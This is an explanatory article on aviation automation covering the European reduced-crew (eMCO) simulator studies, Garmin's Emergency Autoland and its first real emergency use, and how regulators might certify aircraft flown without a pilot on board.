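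Rutten and colleagues cite American accident records from 1980 to 1989 in the single-pilot report. In scheduled airline flying, the other pilot landed safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations. In charter and other on-demand flying, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

Total collapse is also the rarest and most obvious form of incapacitation. In a survey for the study, pilots reported noticing "subtle" incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many of the answers probably describe exhaustion, but that is also a hazard when the other pilot is asleep.

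An eMCO aircraft would therefore need to detect that its only waking pilot was unwell, wake the other one and fly safely in the meantime. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no equipment that could detect the full range of signs as well as a colleague can. Cameras and eye trackers can detect drowsiness but may be less reliable when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. Software can check for illogical control inputs, but in cruise a pilot may make no inputs for a long time. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but this could be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

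### Equivalent level of safety as a test

The researchers asked whether eMCO could offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning at least as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Answering this requires some measure of what the second pilot adds. They had no such figure, so they went through about two dozen situations, from a routine handover to a fuel leak or a hijacking. For each, they asked what the second pilot does today and whether anything else could do it equally well.

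This is arguably stricter than the manufacturers intended. They promise an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so a gain in one area could offset a loss in another. For example, two hours of sleep might make a pilot more alert for the landing. But the study could not establish whether pilots would be better rested, so it had no evidence of gains to weigh against the losses.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

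In September 2024, nine crews of two each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of sleeping, and came back two or three minutes after being called. To simulate recovery from sleep, they were supposed to take no part in the work until 15 minutes after the call.

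The first scenario was a medical problem on a flight to Buenos Aires. Over 35 minutes the cabin crew reported that a passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in critical condition. Meanwhile strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and five waited for the last one. One of these five headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He found the mistake when he explained his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead.

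In the second scenario, on the way to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated. All nine pilots recalled the captain, as their instructions required. A second hydraulic system failed as the captain sat down, and the pilot flying had to work through the checklists alone. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because of the warning, a mistake he blamed on his workload.

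Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. For the time they flew alone, the median rating was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. Ratings for the hydraulic failure ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. The returning captains seemed to catch up quickly. In both scenarios they rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots who had been there throughout rated theirs, and many credited the A350's status displays. These are self-ratings, though, and captains may not have known if they had missed something.

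The decisions are more informative than the ratings. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was properly back on duty. Crews changed four of those eight choices after a second opinion. Not all four were mistakes, since the new airport sometimes had a longer runway or better weather. Five captains broke the 15-minute rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one, typically by calculating landing distances or joining the discussion. Several pilots called the rule artificial.

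Rutten and colleagues present the experiment as a search for hazards, because nine crews are too few to estimate how often anything would go wrong. No comparison group flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout. Using the A350 may also have made the concept look better, since pilots said the same failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

### Waking up and staying awake

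DLR ran a smaller experiment in an A320 simulator in which the resting pilots actually slept. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* that ten months of recruiting produced only five crews. They suspect the early start, the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of eMCO put pilots off. Participants arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep. At half past six the first officer lay back in his seat with a blanket and ear plugs, and the captain flew alone.

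The experimenters were interested in sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Published research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. For three of the crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, which ended the rest early, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The first officers in these crews had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. The other two crews completed the full rest period of two and a half hours and had the same engine fire 40 minutes after it ended.

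Their crews were only slightly slower, releasing the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minutes in the other group. But one of the three first officers did not feel fit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. The similar times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless, because the pilots with usable recordings had woken from light sleep, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed.

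Staying awake may have been the harder task. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. The two who flew the full segment rated their boredom 6 out of 7 after an hour and a half. One captain suggested that in an emergency, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, but a single-pilot segment can last two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand over control to a colleague who may still be groggy from sleep.

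### The conclusion and the responses to it

In the final report, dated June 2025, Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalence with today's two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". They give incapacitation detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. EASA, in presenting the result, limits it to current cockpit designs, so a future cockpit might still pass. The study did not prove eMCO unsafe, and the researchers could not assess replacement systems that manufacturers had not described. But under the test, whoever wants the change must demonstrate equivalence, so missing evidence counts against the proposal.

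Flying with one pilot for the whole flight faces greater obstacles than doing so only during cruise. If the pilot were incapacitated near the ground, a system would have to detect it almost instantly and then complete or abort the take-off, or choose an airport and land. Some small aircraft can already land themselves after the pilot is incapacitated. An airliner that could do all of this could, in practice, fly without a pilot.

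EASA had opened a rulemaking task on eMCO alongside the research. It has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology, initially to make flights with two pilots safer. Pilots' associations oppose both proposals. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, argued in *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) that the risks far outweigh the benefits, and the European Cockpit Association also wants two pilots at the controls throughout. Both associations represent people whose jobs are at stake, and manufacturers have a financial interest too, but the study's findings on cross-checking and incapacitation support much of the pilots' case.

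### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the tasks they could not automate. Operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, which Bainbridge argued people are badly placed to do. Their skills fade without practice, and they cannot watch attentively for rare events for more than about half an hour. They also need time to understand what a process is doing before they can control it, which is why some plant operators came in before their shift to get a feel for it. More reliable automation may therefore leave its operator less prepared for a failure.

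The European study partly supports her point about attention. The captains in the A320 simulator became bored and sleepy within the length of a normal eMCO segment, and one became less tired once he had company again. But they had barely slept and could not drink coffee, and the study had no comparison group with two pilots awake. It also measured how the captains felt, not whether they missed anything. They responded promptly when the fire alarm went off, but a silent fault, such as a slowly drifting position reading, would have tested her claim better.

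The evidence on how long people need to catch up is mixed. The A350 captains said they caught up quickly with the help of good displays, but they had been drinking coffee rather than sleeping. The A320 crews whose rest was interrupted found it hard to work as a team again. Neither experiment tested whether skills fade, which would take months or years. The participants were also experienced pilots who had learned to fly as part of a crew. Several worried that pilots who spend long periods alone would have fewer chances to learn from each other.

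Single-pilot operations fit Bainbridge's description most closely, because the aircraft would do nearly all the flying and the pilot would be there to make the decisions nobody had foreseen. One proposed remedy is a ground operator who supervises several flights and steps in when one has a problem. In the single-pilot report, Rutten and colleagues point out that this operator, too, could go from boredom to a sudden heavy workload, and that the effects are not well enough understood.

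## Garmin Autoland: a system that lands when the pilot cannot

Many small turboprops and business jets fly with a single pilot. If that pilot collapses, usually nobody else on board can land the aircraft. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed Emergency Autoland for this situation. Someone can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It then selects an airport, flies the aircraft there, lands it and shuts down the engines.

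The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, traces the idea for Autoland to the 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart. The plane lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board. Garmin began combining its existing autopilot, navigation and synthetic-voice technology in 2011, and the FAA approved the resulting system in 2020 for three aircraft types. More than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

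Autoland reverses the arrangement on most aircraft, where the pilot is the fallback for the automation. It is intended for a situation Garmin calls "bad pilot, good airplane", in which the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works normally.

### From activation to engine shutdown

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a guarded button. It can also start automatically in three situations:

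- **Inactivity.** In the Piper M600, Autoland starts if the autopilot is on and the pilot has not touched the avionics for 15 minutes at 18,000 feet, or for a shorter time higher up. Before that, it chimes and asks whether the pilot is alert. These details come from AIN's *Autoland Is Garmin's Newest Safety Feature* (2019).
- **Unstable flight.** If the aircraft has had to level its own wings and the pilot does not take back control, Autoland follows.
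- **Loss of cabin pressure.** A separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, first takes the aircraft down to air that people can breathe, by default at 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched that function off by then, Autoland starts.

In all three cases, the equipment treats the pilot's inaction as a sign of incapacitation, so it cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who has chosen not to intervene.

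The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a notice for pilots and controllers, describes what happens once Autoland is triggered. The system waits up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic trigger, so that a pilot can stop an accidental activation. A pilot can also cancel it at any time afterward by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. If a passenger presses one of these by mistake, the screens show how to restart Autoland.

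Autoland then sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a mayday call. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic. It then broadcasts a second call with the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes left until landing.

The software chooses an airport by ranking those within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less, on factors including weather, wind, terrain and runway length. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach, and the software favors airports with a control tower. It normally avoids government airfields and airports that handle more than 15 million passengers a year. Recent versions receive digital notices of runway closures, but older ones may pick a closed runway.

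The aircraft flies to the start of the final approach, circling there to descend if it is too high. It lowers the flaps and landing gear and uses satellite navigation to follow the approach down. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, helps time the flare, when the nose rises slightly just before touchdown. The aircraft brakes along the centreline and stops. In most installations it also shuts down the engines, so that nobody walks into a turning propeller. It stays on the runway and keeps broadcasting that the runway is blocked.

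Autoland does only part of a pilot's job. It cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon a landing if something is on the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. Both the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority state that it does not respond to the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the controllers' federation IFATCA, states that it does, but the two regulators are the better authority.

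Controllers therefore have to keep other aircraft out of the way. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) changed the controllers' rulebook so that an automated transmission can declare an emergency, just as a pilot's call can. IFATCA is still concerned that controllers may not get enough warning, because there is no standard international message for an aircraft flying itself in an emergency.

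### Certification for emergencies only

The FAA (2025) lists design features that need special attention when a manufacturer seeks approval for a small aeroplane. The agency lists automatic landing twice, once for emergency use only and once for normal operations, and warns against confusing the two.

For the emergency version, the applicant has to define the intended functions, list the failure conditions and classify their severity, as for any other system. But the FAA calls many of its rules for small aeroplanes "pilot-centric" and accepts that parts of an emergency autoland may be unable to comply with them. In AIN's demonstration flight, for example, the wheels came down while the landing-gear switch stayed in the "up" position. That could mislead a pilot, but a passenger is unlikely to notice.

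For each rule that the design cannot meet, the applicant identifies compensating features and asks the FAA to find that they provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA decides separately for each installation. Under the FAA's newer rules for small aeroplanes, the applicant uses an accepted method of compliance instead of requesting this finding.

The FAA's list and its notices about Autoland give no failure rate or development assurance level for the system. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that regulators accepted lower reliability because the alternative is an aircraft with no capable pilot, an explanation that does not appear in the FAA documents. He described losing the crew as a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the flight has little chance of ending well. Garmin argued that a system used only then did not need to meet the 10⁻⁹ standard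 of airliners, which would have made it too expensive for small aircraft. Straub said the FAA and EASA generally agreed.

Straub would not say which requirements the regulators had relaxed or to what level Garmin had developed the software, and the FAA did not say either. The FAA told The Air Current that it accepts emergency systems to avert serious incidents if they perform as intended and comply with the regulations. That statement is compatible with Straub's explanation but does not confirm it.

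### Why airliners need more

Airliners have landed automatically for decades. Crews use these landings as a normal way to arrive, sometimes when they could not see well enough to land by hand. In the most demanding form, Category III, the aircraft follows radio beams from the runway's instrument landing system in very low visibility, so the airport needs suitable equipment too. Straub told The Air Current that the Category III standards require two or three of each critical element, including autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation receivers. If an aircraft had only one autopilot and it failed a few metres above the ground in fog, the crew would have almost no time to recover.

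Airliner crews also have to supervise the landing. AIN's *FAA Warns Pilots* (2021) describes an FAA alert prompted by several deviations during automatic landings. In one 2018 case, a crew landed automatically in fairly good weather without telling controllers, and a departing aircraft disturbed the radio beam. The FAA reminded pilots to stay alert throughout such landings. An airliner has duplicated equipment and two pilots ready to disconnect it, whereas Autoland must land without a pilot and with less redundancy. In 2020 a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a version of Autoland for routine use "would be much tougher" to certify.

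### The arithmetic of an emergency system

The risk that remains with an emergency-only system is the chance of needing it multiplied by the chance that it then fails, plus the risk from unwanted activations.

Suppose that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, about the limit under aviation medicine's 1% rule, and that every such flight crashes without help. Suppose also that Autoland fails in one landing out of a hundred, that every failure causes a crash, and that the system activates unnecessarily once in 100,000 flight hours. All these figures except the first are invented.

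| Situation | Automatic landings per flight hour | Chance of a crash | Crashes per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot incapacitated, no Autoland | None | Certain | 10⁻⁶ |
| Pilot incapacitated, Autoland lands | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Unwanted activation, pilots cancel 999 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unwanted activation, pilots never cancel | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Routine use on one-hour flights, nobody supervises | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² |

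A system that crashed on one landing in a hundred would be intolerable in routine use, but if used only after the pilot is incapacitated, it would prevent 99 out of 100 deaths. Even a system that failed one time in ten would be much better than none. To bring crashes after incapacitation down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system would have to land successfully 999 times in 1,000. In unsupervised routine use, the same limit would allow one failure in a billion landings.

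This also makes the evidence easier to get. Garmin had flown more than 800 automatic test landings by late 2019. If none had failed, they would give 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 1 in 270. No flight test programme could show a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence.

Unwanted activations, however, can happen on any flight, even with a healthy pilot at the controls. In the example, they add almost nothing to the risk as long as pilots cancel them. If pilots never did, they would cause ten times as many crashes as failed rescues do, and at one activation in 10,000 hours they would eliminate the whole benefit. So the trigger may need stricter assurance than the landing, and the case for tolerating a less reliable landing still depends on a pilot noticing and stopping false alarms.

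IFATCA describes an incident in September 2024 in which an unidentified object hit a Cirrus Vision Jet on approach to Austin, Texas. Preliminary data showed that Autoland then activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft himself.

The argument that the flight would otherwise crash also applies only to the people on board. People in other aircraft or in vehicles on the runway were in no danger before Autoland selected the airport. Radio calls and controllers protect them, so the certainty of a crash without Autoland does not justify poor reliability in that protection.

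### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The 1984 aircraft had received Autoland in a refit ten months earlier. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on its way to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, where it landed safely. Garmin called this the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency.

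The pilots were conscious throughout and chose not to cancel Autoland. In a statement printed in King Air Magazine, their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said they made that choice because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and had to use either all of the automation or none of it. The company said they monitored the system and were ready to take over.

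### Outside the assumed case

The flight manual supplement for the King Air limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Franklin's article for EASA, *Emergency Autoland* (2021), likewise advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. But King Air Magazine calls it a tool for other emergencies too, and AIN suggested in 2019 that it could save a pilot trapped above widespread fog. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it. American regulations also let the pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the company cited this authority.

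The reliability argument for Autoland assumes that the aircraft would otherwise crash, which no longer holds when two capable pilots are aboard. If such a crew would crash in one of 10,000 comparable emergencies, a system that fails in one of every 100 fails 100 times as often. It would be as safe as the crew only if the pilots caught 99 of every 100 failures.

Garmin designed Autoland for frightened passengers, whom it wanted to keep off the controls, and not for pilots supervising it. The King Air pilots found that they could talk to controllers only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing. The manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training for supervising it. An applicant would have to settle these matters before taking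 credit for operator action. Garmin did not need that credit because it had assumed that the pilots could do nothing.

The certification does not show that the crew's choice was the safer one, but they may still have chosen well. Autoland may fail far less often than one time in a hundred, and pilots who have just lost cabin pressure in icing conditions may be less reliable than usual.

The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating the activation and might update training and procedures, depending on what it found. Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, and the company expects to improve the system as more activations occur. Cirrus's whole-aircraft parachute, introduced in 1998, is a precedent for wider use. Other pilots at first criticised some who deployed it when they might have landed, but its use is now normal. If the same happens with Autoland, capable pilots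 may use it far more often than pilots become incapacitated. In the example above, one unsupervised use per 10,000 flight hours would cause as many crashes as incapacitation did before Autoland.

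## Aircraft with no pilot on board

Garmin's Autoland takes over from a pilot who was flying the aircraft minutes earlier. Several companies want to fly with no pilot on board, either in aeroplanes that carry only cargo or in air taxis whose passengers cannot fly the aircraft. In most of these projects, a remote pilot supervises from the ground over a data link. The makers cannot argue, as Garmin did, that the aircraft would otherwise crash, because the operator could have put a pilot on board. They have to show that the aircraft is safe on ordinary flights, under rules written on the assumption that a pilot is on board.

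### Where the rules for small aeroplanes mention a pilot

In the United States, aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats must meet Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations. Since 2017 most of Part 23 has set out results to achieve instead of designs to follow. For example, a rule might require the aeroplane to protect its occupants in an emergency landing, and either seat belts or airbags could satisfy it. The applicant and the FAA agree on the means of compliance, which are the specific criteria the design must meet, and on the methods, such as tests and analyses, for showing that it meets them.

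Many of these rules still refer to a "pilot" or "flightcrew". AC377, a committee on autonomy at the standards body ASTM International, examined them in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (2025). The white paper lists nine contributors, none of whom works for the FAA: two each from Northrop Grumman, Reliable Robotics and Wisk, one each from Joby Aviation and NASA, and a consultant who also advises AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles. Reliable Robotics and Wisk are developing aircraft that fly without a pilot on board, so several contributors' employers would benefit if the FAA accepted the paper's conclusion.

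The appendix sorts 32 paragraphs of Part 23 by type. The counts below come from that appendix, but a chart in the paper swaps the figures for structure and system design.

| What the rules concern | Paragraphs | Example of a rule's purpose | How an aeroplane without a pilot could comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and commands passing to and from the crew | 13 | The crew knows the state of the engines | Test the displays of the remote pilot's station, where the remote pilot has that duty |
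| Aerodynamics and handling | 7 | Trim keeps the aeroplane on a steady path | Analyse and flight-test the automatic trim |
| Structure | 3 | A bird cannot come through the windscreen | Run the usual test, or none if there is no windscreen |
| Emergencies on board | 3 | The crew can put out a fire without leaving their seats | Test automatic fire detection and suppression |
| System design | 2 | Essential functions survive strong radio fields | Test the electronics on the ground |
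| Repeatable performance | 2 | The cockpit layout does not tire or mislead the crew | Test against the duties the remote crew actually has |
| Accuracy of stated performance | 2 | The aeroplane lands within its published distance | Repeat automatic landings across the approved conditions |

The contributors argue that each of these rules exists to prevent a hazard, and that the hazard remains when the pilot moves to the ground. They call the result a rule is meant to secure its safety intent, and argue that this still applies but that a maker can achieve it in another way. A hand-held fire extinguisher is useless in an empty aeroplane, but the requirement is meant to stop a fire from spreading, which an automatic system can do. They leave open whether passengers should have an extinguisher on an aeroplane with no crew. They conclude that the FAA can certify a wide variety of uncrewed aircraft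 under the existing Part 23, in some cases with special conditions, which are extra requirements that a regulator writes for one unusual design.

This works well for structure and handling. A control linkage has to withstand the force on it whether a hand or an electric motor supplies that force. It is less convincing for the largest group, the 13 paragraphs about information and commands. Several rules on the crew's displays and controls require whatever the crew needs for its "duties", and the contributors reason that such a requirement doesn't apply if the function is fully automatic and leaves no duties on board. But the maker decides which duties remain, and so influences which rules apply. The safety of the result depends on whether the maker has accounted for everything a pilot would have done.

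### Rating the failures again

The white paper's main argument about the hazard assessment concerns failures that engineers have rated as minor only because they counted on the operator to act. On the paper's scale, a minor failure condition may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, or 10⁻³ per hour. Without the pilot, the same failure may be catastrophic in the worst case, and the ordinary process then sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 10,000 times stricter. (The FAA is less strict with small aeroplanes than with airliners, for which the limit is 10⁻⁹.)

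Such a change usually means a different design. Suppose one computer performs the function and fails once in 1,000 hours. Two independent computers would both fail during the same one-hour flight about once in a million flights (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶), which is still ten times too often. Three would reduce the figure to 10⁻⁹, provided that no single fault or shared software error could disable all of them. The developers would also have to work to a higher assurance level than a minor failure condition requires.

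The paper compares this with another proposal for dealing with the pilot's absence, making every limit ten times stricter. It calls that rule arbitrary and says it misunderstands the safety process. In the paper's example, the rule would move the limit only from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times too lenient for a failure that now destroys the aeroplane because no pilot is there to correct it. The rule would also require failures that no pilot could have corrected, such as controls jamming just above the ground, to become ten times rarer, although their consequences are the same as before.

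Stricter limits for the listed failures would do little about hazards the engineers have missed, though a regulator might still want such limits as a general margin against those hazards.

### Tasks that nobody listed

Engineers can only rerate failure conditions that are already in the hazard assessment, and much of what pilots do never appears there. A pilot may smell fuel before take-off, question a controller's instruction because another aircraft seems to have received the same one, or choose a field to land in after the engine stops. If the maker of an uncrewed version forgets to assign one of these tasks to a system or a remote pilot, rerating the listed failures will not reveal the omission.

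Part 23 requires each intended function to work across the approved operating conditions, but does not specify which functions an aircraft must have. ASTM International's contributors consider this appropriate because the operating rules already set out what has to happen during a flight, and the FAA checks compliance with them before it approves an operation. But the contributors also say it is difficult to show that a list of functions is complete and correct when the surroundings can vary in so many combinations. The industry has agreed methods for dealing with combinations of failures, but the contributors acknowledge that it has no guideline for combinations of circumstances and would need one to validate the list.

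The same ASTM committee reviewed the operating rules in 2022. According to ASTM International's *Making Autonomous Flight a Reality*, it examined 3,171 lines of Part 91, the general rules for flying in American airspace, and found no obstacle to autonomous flight in 85% of them. About 10% needed a small adjustment, such as replacing the word "person". Another 4% were large barriers, mostly because of the definition of "pilot in command". One of the lead writers suggested extending that definition to include "an appropriately certified automated system".

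Rewording the rules would not settle what the pilot in command is there to do. Section 91.3 gives that pilot final authority over the flight and permission to break any rule in Part 91 as far as an emergency requires. A manufacturer can turn a rule such as "keep clear of other aircraft" into a function and test it, but Section 91.3 specifies no action and leaves the pilot to find one. It therefore cannot help a designer complete the list of functions for emergencies, where something is most likely to be missing.

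Another ASTM International white paper, *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, points out that only the pilot in command, and not the airline as an organisation, has the authority to depart from the rules in an emergency during a flight. It suggests that operators could get advance approval for set responses that depart from the rules, which would help with foreseen emergencies. It leaves open whether automation could ever judge for itself when to break a rule.

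The Aerospace Industries Association recommends dividing the pilot's job into functions and certifying them one by one. It cites a list of what pilots do from the makers of small aircraft, with nine headings that include navigation, communication, basic airmanship and emergency procedures. Neither this list nor the eleven categories from Alves and colleagues includes a way to check for completeness, and a heading such as "emergency procedures" leaves most of the detail unspecified.

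Airline data give some idea of how much these tasks matter. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a joint FAA and industry working group on flight-deck automation, drew on observers' reports from ordinary flights as well as on accidents and incidents. It found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. They also routinely coped with unplanned events such as late changes from air traffic control, and the report concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to do this. NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019) applied the one-in-five figure to some 244 million airline departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016. That gives about 49 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction, compared with roughly 310 accidents attributable to human error.

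Most of the 49 million malfunctions were probably harmless, and automation could have dealt with many of the others, so that number is not a count of accidents that pilots prevented. The figures also come from airliners with two pilots rather than small cargo aeroplanes. But they show that accident statistics, which mostly record pilots' mistakes, are a poor guide to what would happen without pilots. A hazard assessment should contain most of the malfunctions, but it may omit a late runway change or a line of thunderstorms because neither is a failure of anything on the aircraft.

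AIA adds that for many of these tasks there is no measured human standard for a machine to match.

*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), treats all this as unfinished research and names safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in the field. The task force's co-leader, Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, also contributed to the Part 23 white paper and chairs the ASTM committee. The two positions are compatible, because the existing rules may adequately state what is required even if nobody yet has a complete method for showing that an aircraft meets them.

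### The remote pilot and the link

A remote pilot could keep some of the tasks that are hardest to specify. The safety argument can rely on this only if the remote pilot has the right information and a way to act on it, so the argument must also cover the control station. Part 23 covers only the aircraft, but ASTM International notes that the FAA can require, as a condition of the aircraft's certificate, that operators use a control station meeting stated requirements. How closely a regulator should examine the station would depend on how much the remote pilot has to do.

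An applicant may want credit for a remote pilot's action in the same way as for a pilot on board, but the remote pilot can act only while the link to the aircraft is working. Consider the failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours and is catastrophic if nobody corrects it. If the link is down for a thousandth of the time and the remote pilot always corrects the failure when the link works, the aeroplane would crash about once in a million hours, which is ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Meeting the limit would require a link that is down for no more than one hour in 10,000 and a remote pilot who never fails to correct the malfunction. Even that would not be enough if the same electrical fault could cause the malfunction and cut the link.

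Designers therefore have to assume that the aircraft will sometimes lose its link and have to finish the flight without it. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link sends the transponder code 7400, and controllers expect it to follow a route its operator arranged beforehand. Others can then predict where the aircraft will go, but this doesn't help if the route has become unsafe. Until the link returns, nobody can use the authority in section 91.3 to do something else, unless regulators accept instructions loaded before take-off as an exercise of that authority, a question the ASTM committee leaves open.

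Talking to controllers is also a problem, because a remote pilot's voice normally has to travel over the same link. AIA wants telephone-style connections on the ground between remote pilots and controllers, and protected radio frequencies for the link.

Remote control can also create new hazards. Part 23 requires a way to shut down and restart an engine in flight. The white paper's appendix notes that a remote command could meet this requirement, but that someone might misuse it in a cyberattack. The appendix leaves open whether meeting the rule this way would make the aircraft safer.

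### A converted cargo aeroplane

Reliable Robotics, a company founded in California in 2017, is converting the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engined turboprop common on small cargo routes. Because the FAA has already approved the basic aeroplane, the company can reuse much of the evidence for its structure and handling and concentrate on the changes.

The FAA agreed in 2022 which rules would apply to Reliable Robotics' system. The company said then that the autopilot would stay engaged from taxi to braking after landing, and that a single pilot on board would handle abnormal procedures. The certification plan that the FAA accepted in 2023 uses existing regulations, with no special conditions or exemptions, according to Aerospace Testing International's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics plan to certify autonomous cargo aircraft*. This gives limited support to the ASTM committee's view that the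 existing rules are enough, because two of the committee's nine contributors work for the company and the first version still has a pilot on board for anything unusual.

Approval is taking much longer than the company expected. AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024) gave 2025 as the likely date. In October 2026, chief executive Robert Rose expected it in another 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2028. UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also gives his estimate that the next step, approval to move the pilot to a ground station, could take at least three years, or until late 2029 at the earliest.

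What would replace the pilot at that point is only partly settled. Reliable Robotics told Congress that the FAA had agreed the detailed plans and means of compliance for the project. The company still has to produce the evidence and the FAA has to accept it. Three elements stand out in the company's accounts of its work:

- **A remote pilot.** In tests with NASA, a pilot in a control centre in Mountain View operated a Caravan at Hollister, another Californian town.
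- **A control link.** Reliable Robotics (2026) is testing links and helping to write standards for them, so that the aircraft can fly under instrument flight rules in all classes of airspace.
- **A system for avoiding other aircraft.** It combines a radar on the aeroplane with ACAS X, collision-avoidance software that the FAA developed.

The third watches for traffic in place of the pilot. In an account of tests for the FAA, Reliable Robotics said that it gives alerts and guidance to a remote pilot, who remains responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. But when the company announced its selection for a federal trial programme in March 2026, it said that the system resolves conflicts autonomously. The difference matters most when the link is down, because a remote pilot who cannot send commands cannot act on guidance. The tests showed that the software has to behave differently near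 airports, where small aircraft fly close together in the traffic pattern.

The federal programme lets companies fly before full certification so that the FAA can collect data for future standards. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected the company's test operations to start in August 2026, but flights at Albuquerque began in October. According to Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, the programme runs for three years and may allow commercial cargo flights before certification. In the first demonstration, the Caravan taxied, took off and landed automatically. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) reports that a safety pilot was on board while a second pilot supervised from Mountain View. The article's date for the flight, 21 October, must be wrong because Ryan (2026), in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at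 Albuquerque Sunport*, covered it the day before. The FAA did not tell Ryan whether anyone was on board. If there was a safety pilot, the flight tested the automation with a pilot still available to take over.

### A pilotless air taxi in China

The Chinese company EHang makes the EH216-S, a two-passenger electric aircraft with 16 rotors that takes off and lands vertically. It flies a pre-programmed route, and passengers have no flight controls. According to Africanews' *Japan* (2026), it can reach 120 km/h and travel about 30 km on one charge.

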